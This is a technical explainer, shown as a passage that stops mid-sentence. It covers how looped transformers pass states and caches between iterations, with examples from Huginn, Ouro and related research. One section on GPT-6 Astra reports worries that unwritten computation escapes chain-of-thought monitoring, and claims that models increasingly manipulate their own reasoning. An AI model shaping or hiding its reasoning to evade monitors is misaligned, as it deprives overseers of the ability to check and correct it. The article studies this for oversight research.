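# Access to earlier iteration states in looped and universal transformers

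## What is a looped transformer, and what does each pass hand to the next?

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers to the same text several times, starting each pass from the result of the previous one. Ordinary transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, send the text through each layer once. Looping gives a network with few layers the depth of one with many. As a side effect, it can also give the model access to its own earlier computation, which an ordinary transformer has only in limited ways. The extent of this access depends on exactly what each pass returns to the block as input.

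### Layers, the residual stream and the cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and keeps one such vector at every token position while the computation runs. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, in two steps:

x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

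The MLP, a small feedforward network, works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Then it compares the current token's query only with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream.

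After the last layer, an output head converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the new token. The keys and values of the older tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. When layer 20 processes the new token, it reads from the cache only the keys and values that layer 20 computed for earlier tokens. Within a single token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

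A model's depth is the number of steps that must run one after another to produce a token, and it limits how long a calculation the model can finish in one go. Current models get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back, which is known as chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem. Looping is another way around the limit, and it doesn't write intermediate results into the text.

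### The looped update

Suppose the designer takes a stack of layers and runs it a second time on its own output, with the same parameters. Using the same parameters every time is weight tying. One application of the shared block is a pass; the literature also says loop, iteration or recurrence. The general rule is

h_(t+1) = F(h_t, e)

Here h_t is the iteration state, the residual stream at all token positions at the end of pass t. F is the shared block, and e is the encoded input. Many designs feed e into the block again at every pass, which is called input injection.

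Pass t may involve several layers of attention and many intermediate vectors, but at a given token the next pass receives only h_t and e. An intermediate result from pass t is preserved to the extent that it affected h_t. The states of earlier passes are not in the formula, so their information can reach a later pass only through h_t or the cache. Each pass writes its own keys and values, and designs differ in how many of these they keep.

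### Huginn: a random start and the input at every pass

Much of the research on looping uses Huginn-0125. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained the model on 800 billion tokens and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two input layers (the "prelude"), a repeated block of four, and two output layers (the "coda"). With 32 passes through the repeated block, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

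For the prompt "Two plus five equals", the prelude looks up the vector for the last token, "equals", and runs it through its two layers, where attention mixes in information from the earlier words. The result is e, a vector of 5,280 numbers that stays the same from here on. The software then draws a random starting state h_0 of the same size, which carries no information about the prompt.

In the first pass, the block joins h_0 and e into a vector of 10,560 numbers, and a learned matrix compresses it back to 5,280. Four layers then process this vector, each with attention to the earlier tokens. A normalisation step rescales the output to a standard size to give h_1. The second pass does the same with h_1 and the unchanged e. The block receives no input indicating the pass number. After the chosen number of passes, the coda turns the last state into probabilities over 65,536 possible next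 tokens, of which "seven" should be the most likely.

Why start from noise, and why repeat the input? Geiping and colleagues explain the design by analogy with gradient descent, the standard method of improving a guess step by step. A toy case makes the point. Let the task be to find a number y, and let each pass move the guess x halfway towards it:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ½(y − x_t)

With y = 6, a start at 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. A start at 100 gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and also approaches 6. Researchers call this path independence, meaning that the end result doesn't depend on the starting state. Losing the starting state can be harmless here because y enters at every pass. The rule x_(t+1) = ½x_t, which has no y, also reaches the same result from any start, but that result is 0 whatever the input was. So a block with input injection can lose every trace of its starting state and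 still have access to the prompt, while a block without injection loses the prompt as well, because the prompt entered only through the starting state.

Training pushed Huginn towards this behaviour. Each training step used a random number of passes, drawn from a distribution with a mean of about 32 and a long tail of much larger values, and backpropagated through only the last eight. Since any pass could be the last, the model had to produce states that the coda could decode at many depths. The trained model's scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with more passes, up to an amount of computation that Geiping and colleagues equate with that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

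### Ouro: the whole stack, four times

The Ouro models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, come from a group led from ByteDance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times Huginn's amount. Ouro has no prelude and no coda apart from the embedding table and the output head. The model runs its entire stack of layers, then runs it again on the result, four times in all:

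h_0 = embedding of the text, h_(t+1) = F(h_t)

Ouro's update rule omits the encoded input e. For the token "equals", the first pass starts from the token's embedding vector. The second starts from the first pass's output, and nothing supplies the embedding again at this position. If the fourth pass is to use the fact that the token was "equals", the first three must have preserved that information. Geiping and colleagues argue that such a process is unstable because its outcome depends only on its starting point. Their argument applies to blocks that run indefinitely, but Ouro stops after four passes, long before it would have to converge.

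Ouro, like Huginn, normalises the state at the end of the stack before passing it on, so the next pass receives the direction of each token's vector but not its original length.

Ouro also differs from Huginn in how it uses the intermediate states. After each pass, the output head makes a prediction from h_t, and training scores all four predictions, so each h_t has to support a prediction as well as serve as input to the next pass. An exit gate, a single linear layer, also reads h_t and outputs λ_t, the probability of stopping at that pass if the model hasn't stopped earlier. The computation ends once the accumulated probability of stopping crosses a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability after two passes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the computation there.

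Without a correction, training shifts all the weight to the last pass, because late passes predict a little better, so they receive more of the training signal and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a term that rewards spreading the weight evenly over the passes. They then freeze the language model and train only the gate, with a target that depends on whether the latest pass lowered the prediction error by more than a small margin. The gate receives the state of only one pass, so it has to estimate the difference between two passes from whatever traces of the computation's progress that state contains.

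Zhu and colleagues report that the two Ouro models match ordinary transformers of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, networks could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but looping improved performance on tasks that require combining stored facts.

### From the Universal Transformer to 2026

The Universal Transformer, published by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues in 2018, a year after the original transformer, applied one layer repeatedly, added a signal for the current step number, and could halt earlier at some positions than at others. In 2019, Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced deep equilibrium models. If a weight-tied block with input injection would eventually reach a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged, these models use a numerical solver to look for that state directly instead of running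 the passes. Training doesn't require storing the intermediate states either. The output layers receive only the solver's final state, not the states it went through to get there.

Other researchers in those years tied weights just to save memory. Around 2022, work on small "deep thinking" networks produced models that learned to solve larger puzzles by running longer. This work established the practice of combining input injection with random starting states, which Huginn later adopted.

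In larger language models the number of passes has since come down. Huginn trained with an average of 32 passes and Ouro with four. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with public weights that was trained on 28 trillion tokens, runs its 22 layers twice. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, this takes almost twice the computation of a single pass but no additional memory for weights, and its developers found that more than two passes brought barely any gain. The literature survey in a September 2026 blog post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, lists Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 with two passes, as the largest looped model to date. An AI model wrote that survey and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so Loopie's ranking is less certain than the trend toward fewer passes, which the other three models already show.

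Pass counts may not stay low. Wilson (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, raised the number of passes during training, so that the network grew deeper as it learned. A 7.4-billion-parameter model grown this way matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a standard set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the computation, and the advantage increased with scale. Growing a network without shared weights had a similar effect, so the gain comes more from growth than from weight sharing. But when training data are scarce and must be repeated, Wilson finds that plain looping also helps, and that the best number of passes rises with scale.

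Two studies from October 2026 change what one pass hands to the next. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Ma (2026) removes the component of the state that points along the input. The state already has this component by the later passes, and in existing schemes it can amplify or cancel the newly injected input. With the component removed, prediction improved at every model size tested, from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

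*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) adds a third item to what each pass hands to the next. Liu observed that in long runs, noisy updates overwrite correct intermediate deductions and sometimes undo finished solutions. The remedy, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of past states alongside the current one, with learned rules for what to retain and how much of each new update to accept. The summary stays the same size regardless of the number of passes. With 7 million parameters, InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. These figures come from puzzle networks and can't be assumed to hold for language models, but they suggest that in the plain design, the state alone doesn't reliably preserve what earlier passes worked out.

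### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026 because of GPT-6 Astra. Two days before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, described the technique as "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and wrote that OpenAI had used it for a portion of the architecture. The worry was about oversight, because OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chains of thought, and computation inside the passes does not appear there. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself.

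Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X on 2 September, blaming "confused reporting" and stating that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The depth of a computation graph is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to run in sequence, which in an ordinary transformer is roughly the number of layers (吕, 2026, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*). On that reading, Astra may repeat layers, but its depth, counting repeats, is at most about twice GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four passes.

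If that is right, the architecture itself matters little. Raschka calls looping a tiny tweak and points out that a larger ordinary model also does more of its work out of sight. According to the blog post, too, a 32-layer stack run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer stack run once. But this comparison leaves out a possibility raised by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom the post quotes: OpenAI may now be using few passes and could increase the number with little effort. The depth of an ordinary stack can't be increased so easily.

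The word "depth" is also ambiguous. Baert (2026), in *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, notes that Pachocki's statement leaves open whether depth counts the steps for one token or for a whole generated text. The two can differ greatly in a looped model, depending on how the cache works, and OpenAI had not disclosed Astra's cache design. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure for such cases. It treats readable text as a bottleneck and defines depth as what the model can do between bottlenecks.

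Baert also tested models on long chains of small arithmetic steps with written reasoning switched off. The chain length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. Some of the lead came from statistical shortcuts, and it shrank to about three times on versions of the test that block them. So Astra does far more unwritten work than its predecessors, but this is weak evidence about its architecture, since better training could produce the same result at the same depth.

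OpenAI addressed the subject again within days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and it has much more control over the content of its chain of thought. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not account for the added control. Pachocki (2026), an essay published in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, gives three reasons why reading chains of thought is becoming less reliable: models now mix their reasoning with supervised communication and tool use, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. The essay does not discuss Astra's architecture. Kahn understood Pachocki to have promised more details about the architecture, but in the reply quoted in the blog post, Pachocki promised only to explain why monitoring is getting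 harder.

None of this shows how many passes Astra makes, whether the input enters at each pass, or which keys and values the cache keeps. These details determine what a later pass can get from an earlier one, and for now the best place to study them is in models with public weights, especially Huginn and Ouro.

### Four questions about an earlier state

Suppose Huginn is on its twentieth pass. The question "Does the model have access to h_5, the state it produced fifteen passes earlier?" could mean at least four things, and the answers can differ.

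- Can the state be reached? There has to be some route, through the chain of later states or through the cache, by which information from h_5 gets to pass 20.
- Does the later pass use it? Information can arrive and make no difference to what the block computes.
- Can an outside observer read it? A researcher can save every state to disk as the model runs and train a classifier on the copies, including states of which the model itself has kept nothing.
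- Can the model report it? That would take a correct statement, in the model's own output, about what h_5 contained, and one that depends on h_5 rather than on a plausible guess from the prompt.

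## Does looping remove the barrier that keeps a transformer from reading its own computation?

In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read what a higher layer has computed only through the text the model generates, a limit called the feedforward barrier. Looping gets around this limit in one sense, because on the second pass the lowest layer of the looped block receives a state that includes what the highest layer computed on the first. Whether that removes the barrier depends on whether one identifies a layer by its parameters or by its place in the order of computation, and the main objection to looping depends on this distinction.

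### What the barrier blocks, and what it lets through

Write x_i^ℓ for the residual stream at token i after layer ℓ. An ordinary transformer computes

x_i^ℓ = Layer_ℓ(x_1^(ℓ−1), …, x_i^(ℓ−1))

Layer ℓ depends on the outputs of layer ℓ − 1 at the current token and all earlier ones, and through them on all the layers below. Information therefore moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In a 48-layer model, the results of layer 40 can reach layers 41 to 48 but not layer 10, whether at the same token or any later one.

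Information can return to the bottom of the model only through the output token, which becomes input at the next step. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so one token carries at most 16 bits, while the state that produced it consists of 5,280 numbers.

Despite the barrier, an ordinary transformer can read its own computation from earlier tokens, as long as the layer that reads a result is above the layer that produced it. For example, the cached keys and values that layer 20 reads come from residual streams that already contain whatever layers 1 to 19 computed at those tokens, including results that never appeared in the text.

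A model could have plenty of depth and still be unable to return a late result to an early layer. Lack of depth is a separate problem, because a model with 48 layers would run out of steps on a long calculation even if every layer could read every other. Another problem is that very little of the model reads what the last layers add to the stream. Only the output head reads what layer 48 adds, so a result that first appears there can influence later computation only through the choice of the next word. Looping eases both problems because it adds steps and because each pass after the first reads what the top of the block added in the previous pass.

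### A fact stored too low

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Suppose a 24-layer model works out "John Lennon" at layer 15 but stores the fact about his spouse only in layer 8. When layer 8 runs, the residual stream doesn't yet contain "John Lennon", so the layer can't retrieve his spouse. Layers 16 to 24 receive the name but don't store the fact.

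The model fails on the full question, even though it can answer each half separately. If the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is already in the text, so layer 8 can use it immediately. Chain of thought fixes the failure by writing "John Lennon" down first. A second pass fixes it without writing anything, because layer 8 runs again on a state that contains Lennon and adds "Yoko Ono".

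The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), in which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in six ordinary models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by giving "Yoko Ono" in reply to "The spouse of Imagine is". To find the layer at which a name becomes readable, they copied the vector at one token and layer into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector stands for. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate name first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17.

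They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the computation continue from there, which amounts to a manual loop. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the token.

These percentages are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later on failed questions than on correct ones, as the explanation predicts, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

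In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that models work through longer chains in order. They tested questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name became readable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. They infer that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them, and they attribute failures to weak recall or selection. They found no such inversion on two-step questions. Their results therefore don't contradict the explanation that a needed fact is stored in too low a layer for the questions on which Biran and colleagues tested it, but that explanation may not extend to longer chains.

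### Training with and without a loop

Patching a finished model doesn't show what a model would learn if it had a loop from the start. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they could control which facts the models had combined in training. The data had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts. Training included all 40,000 facts, plus 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of them. The test questions each combined two facts from the other 5%, which had never appeared in a two-step question during training.

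An ordinary four-layer transformer failed the task completely. When the same four layers were run twice, the model learned the task after about 7,000 rounds of training, and when they were run four times, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same depth and uses the same amount of computation as four layers run twice, never scored above zero on the held-back facts, however long it trained.

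To find out why, Kohli and colleagues applied the output head to the state after each layer. The eight-layer network found the intermediate entity, even for held-back facts, but then failed at the second step. Its training had never required a held-back fact as a second step, so its upper layers had no copy of those facts. The looped network stored facts in a single set of layers, which it ran again after finding the intermediate entity. The feedforward barrier explains the eight-layer network's failure, and the setting is simple enough to exclude most other explanations.

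Zhu and colleagues ran similar tests while developing Ouro. In one, the model had to evaluate nested sums and products modulo 23 without writing intermediate steps. Each network below applies twelve layers in total, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Distinct layers × passes | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 (no loop) | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
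| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

On the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than twelve separate layers. Six layers run twice had no such advantage, and did worse than the twelve separate layers on medium-length expressions. Looping helped most where a small block could learn one operation and repeat it often.

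A second test used three-step questions in ordinary language about relations between invented people, such as who teaches whom. Networks with more passes needed fewer examples to learn the task. Zhu and colleagues suspect that weight tying helps because training has fewer possible solutions to search through. If so, part of the gain comes from easier learning, and that part would not by itself show that early layers make good use of late results.

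The pattern extends to larger models trained on real text. *Looped Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Le, Doan and colleagues, describes a 2025 comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and a model with 24 separate layers, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). A model with half as many separate layers for storing information would be expected to predict text somewhat worse.

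### The unrolling objection

The smaller Ouro model runs 24 layers four times. This is equivalent to a 96-layer network in which layers 25, 49 and 73 have the same parameters as layer 1. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) notes that a looped transformer run for a fixed number of passes is a special case of an ordinary transformer of the same total depth. A 96-layer network with separate parameters for each layer could copy Ouro's parameters and compute the same function, and with other parameters it could compute functions that Ouro can't. Huginn feeds the input into every pass, which adds connections, but these also run only forward through the network.

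In the unrolled network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 10 of the second pass is layer 34, and it reads the results of layer 24 as any layer reads the ones below it. Layer 10 of the first pass can't read them because it runs before they exist. If the barrier is that earlier steps can't read later ones, looping leaves it unchanged.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives the objection some support. In its design, an ordinary transformer proposes an output state, and a smaller looped module refines that state until it reaches a fixed point. Over training, the transformer's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, and eventually the looped module could be removed at run time with little loss in performance. The transformer, a one-way stack, had learned to produce roughly the state the loop would have reached. The loop still mattered during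 training because it supplied the target for the transformer to learn.

Another form of the objection concerns computation. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues, who developed Loopie, point out that running a model four times in training takes about four times as much computation. They argue that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn, with 32 passes, with one of 112 billion. By that standard, Ouro saves memory but not computation when it matches 8-billion-parameter models.

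The unrolling argument is correct about what networks can compute, but it doesn't establish what they learn. The eight-layer network of Kohli and colleagues could have represented the looped solution by storing every fact twice, once in its lower layers and once in its upper layers, but it never learned to do so in training. Since looping doesn't change how much knowledge each parameter can store, an unlooped network that needs each fact at four depths needs roughly four times as many parameters to store it.

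### What looping does change

Looping adds a second run of the same parameters after the later layers have produced their results, but only if the model repeats its block as a whole. Ouro and Huginn do this, so three layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Loopie instead repeats each layer before moving on, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Layer 1 therefore finishes before layer 3 starts and, as in an ordinary transformer, never receives layer 3's results.

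Gao and colleagues found that Loopie's order overtook whole-block looping after about 1.2 trillion training tokens in their 6-billion-parameter model. They also report that their looped 20-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed an unlooped 30-billion-parameter model that took about as long to train. Looping can evidently improve performance without any route from late layers to early ones, so a looped model's good benchmark scores are weak evidence that it uses such a route.

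Where the route does exist, the early layers must be able to use the states that come back. In an untied network, layer 25 can adapt during training to layer 24's output. In Ouro, that output goes to layer 1, which also has to process raw word embeddings. Gao and colleagues prefer their own order partly because, in a 48-layer model run twice, the third layer would work at depths 3 and 51, where the incoming states may have little in common.

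Merrill and Sabharwal ran into a stricter version of the problem when they designed looped transformers by hand for their proofs. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so if a layer writes to the same place in consecutive passes, the values mix. Their constructions avoid this by erasing intermediate values before the block runs again, which a layer can do by adding the negative of what is there. This gives the next pass a state in a predictable format, but it also destroys the record of how the model reached that state. Training doesn't have to arrive at the same solution, but any block that reads its own output is under some pressure to keep leftover values out of it, which works against recalling earlier steps.

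Looping also lets the operator add passes after training. Kohli and colleagues trained models with at most eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts. With extra passes at run time, the best model handled chains of up to 19. Extra passes helped only models trained with more than four passes. In a related experiment, accuracy on longer chains stopped improving after about 15 passes. The model's margin in favour of the right answer peaked and then shrank with every further pass, an effect known as overthinking. Injecting the input at every pass did not prevent this.

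Ouro was trained with exactly four passes and handles extra ones less well. On a set of olympiad problems, the reasoning version of the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with one pass, 68.6% with two, 76.4% with four and 39.3% with eight. In practice, then, a looped model's depth can usefully be increased at run time only somewhat beyond the depth used in training.

### What extra depth buys

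Complexity theory describes more exactly what extra layers make possible. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. Under standard conjectures, this class excludes two fairly basic tasks: recognising regular languages, which amounts to tracking a state through a long series of changes, and deciding whether a graph contains a path from one point to another.

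Merrill and Sabharwal prove that both become possible if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input length. The graph problem shows why so few passes are enough. Let B_t(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^t links leads from point i to point j. Then

B_(t+1)(i, j) is true if, for some point k, both B_t(i, k) and B_t(k, j) are true.

Each pass joins pairs of known paths, which doubles the length covered, so seven passes are enough for a graph with 128 points. The construction has 17 preparatory layers, a repeated block of two layers and one final layer, which makes 17 + 2 × 7 + 1 = 32 layers for this graph. With 80 layers it could handle about 2.1 billion points. For a graph with n points, it also needs n³ blank padding tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points.

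Other ways of adding computation do worse on these tasks. A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps doesn't take a transformer out of TC⁰, and if the network were made wider instead, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a sequence of permutations. Doubling the length the models could handle took 4.8 more layers, in line with the theory.

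These theorems are about depth, and an ordinary 32-layer transformer gets the same benefit on graphs of up to 128 points. Looping adds the ability to use a single set of parameters for graphs of every size. The construction also shows that a successful loop may need very little access to earlier states. B_(t+1) depends only on B_t, so the seventh pass needs nothing from the first five except what the sixth passes on.

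Looping remains limited even with many more passes. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a padded transformer solves exactly the problems in TC^d when its number of passes grows as the d-th power of the logarithm of the input length. TC^d contains the problems solvable by circuits that have counting gates and a depth that grows at the same rate. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that this result requires numerical precision that grows with the input. At constant precision, the transformer solves exactly the problems in AC^d, whose circuits lack counting gates. Under standard conjectures, chain of thought can solve more problems than either looped transformer if its length is less tightly limited, but it is slower because it produces its steps one at a time.

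Generated text also gives a transformer memory, which passes alone don't. Le and colleagues describe a looped transformer that reproduces m steps of chain of thought in m passes, but it also needs m additional token positions, a wider state and more attention heads.

### Does introspection need unbounded self-simulation?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply a much more demanding standard in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that an AI system must be able to simulate its own operation to keep improving itself without outside help. True introspection, they write, "inherently demands unbounded recursion", meaning that the system has to run a model of its own self-modelling, nested to any depth. A single forward pass can't do this. In their view, looping may ease the limit, but its passes still work on activations rather than on a model of the system's own weights.

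Zhang and colleagues' demand for unbounded recursion doesn't fit their own mathematics. They build on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). They choose the procedure f_T, which takes a program and simulates it for at most T steps. The theorem then gives a program that simulates itself for at most T steps, which they call introspective. They explain that the bound T is essential because without it, the simulation of some programs would never end and the theorem would not apply.

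The formal definition requires only a bounded simulation, and the unbounded version appears only in the discussion of actual language models. Taken literally, the unbounded version would disqualify every physical computer, because finite memory limits how deeply a simulation can be nested. Under the bounded definition, extra passes help because they allow a larger T. Weight tying also helps. A looped block is already an exact simulator of itself, since it would repeat its first pass if given h_0 and the same cache again. In the plain design, however, the second pass receives h_1 instead of h_0.

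Looping doesn't let any layer read the model's parameters as data. This matters for self-improvement because a system can't deliberately rewrite a part of itself that it has no description of. Zhang and colleagues' definition of introspection requires a description of everything the system might change, so increasing Ouro's passes from four to four thousand would bring it no closer to meeting that definition.

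But a model needs much less than this to tell what it computed a moment ago. Zhang and colleagues also cite a criterion that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which a system introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably or more easily than an outside observer could. This doesn't require a description of the weights or unlimited nesting. A looped model could meet the criterion if its second pass picked up one feature of the first pass's result, its report depended on that feature, and an outsider could not have got the same information as easily. An ordinary transformer could also meet it by attending to its states at earlier tokens. On this definition, looping widens a form of access that ordinary transformers already have.

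## Which earlier states can a later pass still reach?

In the standard design, each pass receives only the latest state from earlier passes at the same token, so information computed there in pass 2 reaches pass 4 only if the state from pass 3 retains it. Liu calls this the carry-last rule.

If pass 2 produces the intermediate results 3 and 4, and pass 3 replaces them with their sum, pass 4 receives only 7, which could also have come from 2 and 5. In general, if two different states after pass 2 lead to the same state after pass 3, no later pass at that token can distinguish them. In a model with input injection, pass 4 could recalculate the 3 and the 4 from the prompt, but it couldn't retrieve them from the earlier state.

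### One cache for each pass

Attention provides another route, because a token also reads the keys and values of the tokens before it. In the standard implementation, each pass has its own cache. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) includes this cache in the update rule:

h_i^(t+1) = F(h_i^(t); C_i^(t))

Here h_i^(t) is the state of token i after t passes, and C_i^(t) is the cache for the next pass. Each token's state carries over from one pass to the next, but each pass reads earlier tokens only through its own cache. The third pass at a new token therefore attends to the keys and values that the third pass wrote at earlier tokens, not those from the first or second pass.

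Take the text "Two plus five" and three passes. This is what the third pass at "five" can read:

| | "Two" | "plus" | "five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | Indirect | Indirect | Gone, except for what pass 2 kept |
| Pass 2 | Indirect | Indirect | Direct: the state handed over |
| Pass 3 | Direct: cached keys and values | Direct: cached keys and values | Now running |

The same pattern holds for every other cell. For example, the second pass at "plus" directly reads the state that the first pass left at "plus" and the keys and values that the second pass wrote at "Two". It reads nothing from "five", which comes later in the text.

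The third pass at "five" can reach some indirect cells more easily than others. The first pass at "Two" feeds the second pass at "Two" and the first pass at "plus" and at "five". Combining such steps in every possible way gives nine routes from the first pass at "Two" to the third pass at "five". The first pass at "five" has only one route, through the second pass at "five", so a token's own earlier states are the easiest to lose. The end states of pass 2 at "Two" and "plus" are the easiest indirect cells to read, because the first layer of pass 3 computes its keys and values directly from them.

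The keys and values from the first pass at "five" stay in memory, but only the first pass at later tokens reads them. The first pass at the fourth token can therefore use details from the first pass at "five" that the third pass at "five" could no longer access.

If each pass has its own cache, information never moves from a later pass to an earlier one, even between tokens. For example, the first pass at the hundredth token reads only first-pass results from the previous 99 tokens. A chain of computation therefore can't be longer than the number of passes times the number of layers, however long the text grows, unless it goes through the generated text itself.

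All these caches take up a lot of memory. A model with L layers, width d and T passes stores 2TLd numbers per token, according to *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026). For the four repeated layers of Huginn at 32 passes, that is about 1.35 million numbers per token. At two bytes each, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 11 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters take up. Most changes to the cache are attempts to save memory, and they affect access to earlier passes only as a side effect.

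### Huginn's variants

Geiping and colleagues tried three changes on the finished model without retraining it.

One scheme gives each token a fixed budget of k cache entries, and pass i reads and writes entry i mod k. With k = 4 and 32 passes, pass 5 overwrites what pass 1 wrote, pass 6 overwrites what pass 2 wrote, and so on, until only the entries from passes 29 to 32 remain. When the model generates the next token, the first pass reads entry 1, which now holds the keys and values from pass 29 for every finished token. An early pass can therefore use late results from previous tokens, which it couldn't do if each pass had a separate cache.

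The limit on chains of computation then no longer holds. A result can move from pass 1 to pass 29 at one token, enter pass 1 at the next token and move through the passes again, gaining 28 passes with every token. The answer to Baert's question about what Pachocki meant by depth depends on whether a model's cache has such a route.

On MTBench, a conversation benchmark scored out of ten, Huginn got 5.63 in its standard form and 5.86 with four entries. The gain is too small to count as an improvement, but performance clearly did not drop. Geiping and colleagues explain that all passes use the same key and value matrices, so entries from different passes "match" and can replace one another.

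The second change lets tokens stop early. The software compares the predictions after successive passes and stops once they are nearly identical. If one token stopped after pass 8 and a later token is on pass 20, the earlier token has no pass-20 entry, so the model reads its deepest one, from pass 8. This overwrites nothing. The MTBench score was 5.56, again close to the standard.

Stopping early can do more harm in a long calculation. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to track the state of a machine that changes with every input symbol. The models solved one position per pass, so the answer at position 10 became readable after pass 10. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer became readable, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each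 position four passes later did not reduce accuracy. Evidently, a state can yield the right answer before later positions can build on it. Huginn's rule stops only once the prediction has settled, which may allow enough extra passes, but a conversation benchmark is a weak test of whether it does.

The third change is warm starting, in which the first pass at a new token starts from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. This carries over the whole state, not just the output token. Warm starting reduced the number of passes needed to settle by one or two on average. Later passes may not preserve much of the earlier state, however, because Huginn tends to reach the same result from any starting state.

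### Designs that share one cache

Other models adopt a smaller cache from the start of training. LoopCoder-v2, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, uses a design called the Parallel Loop Transformer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, give its rule for the input to the next pass at token i:

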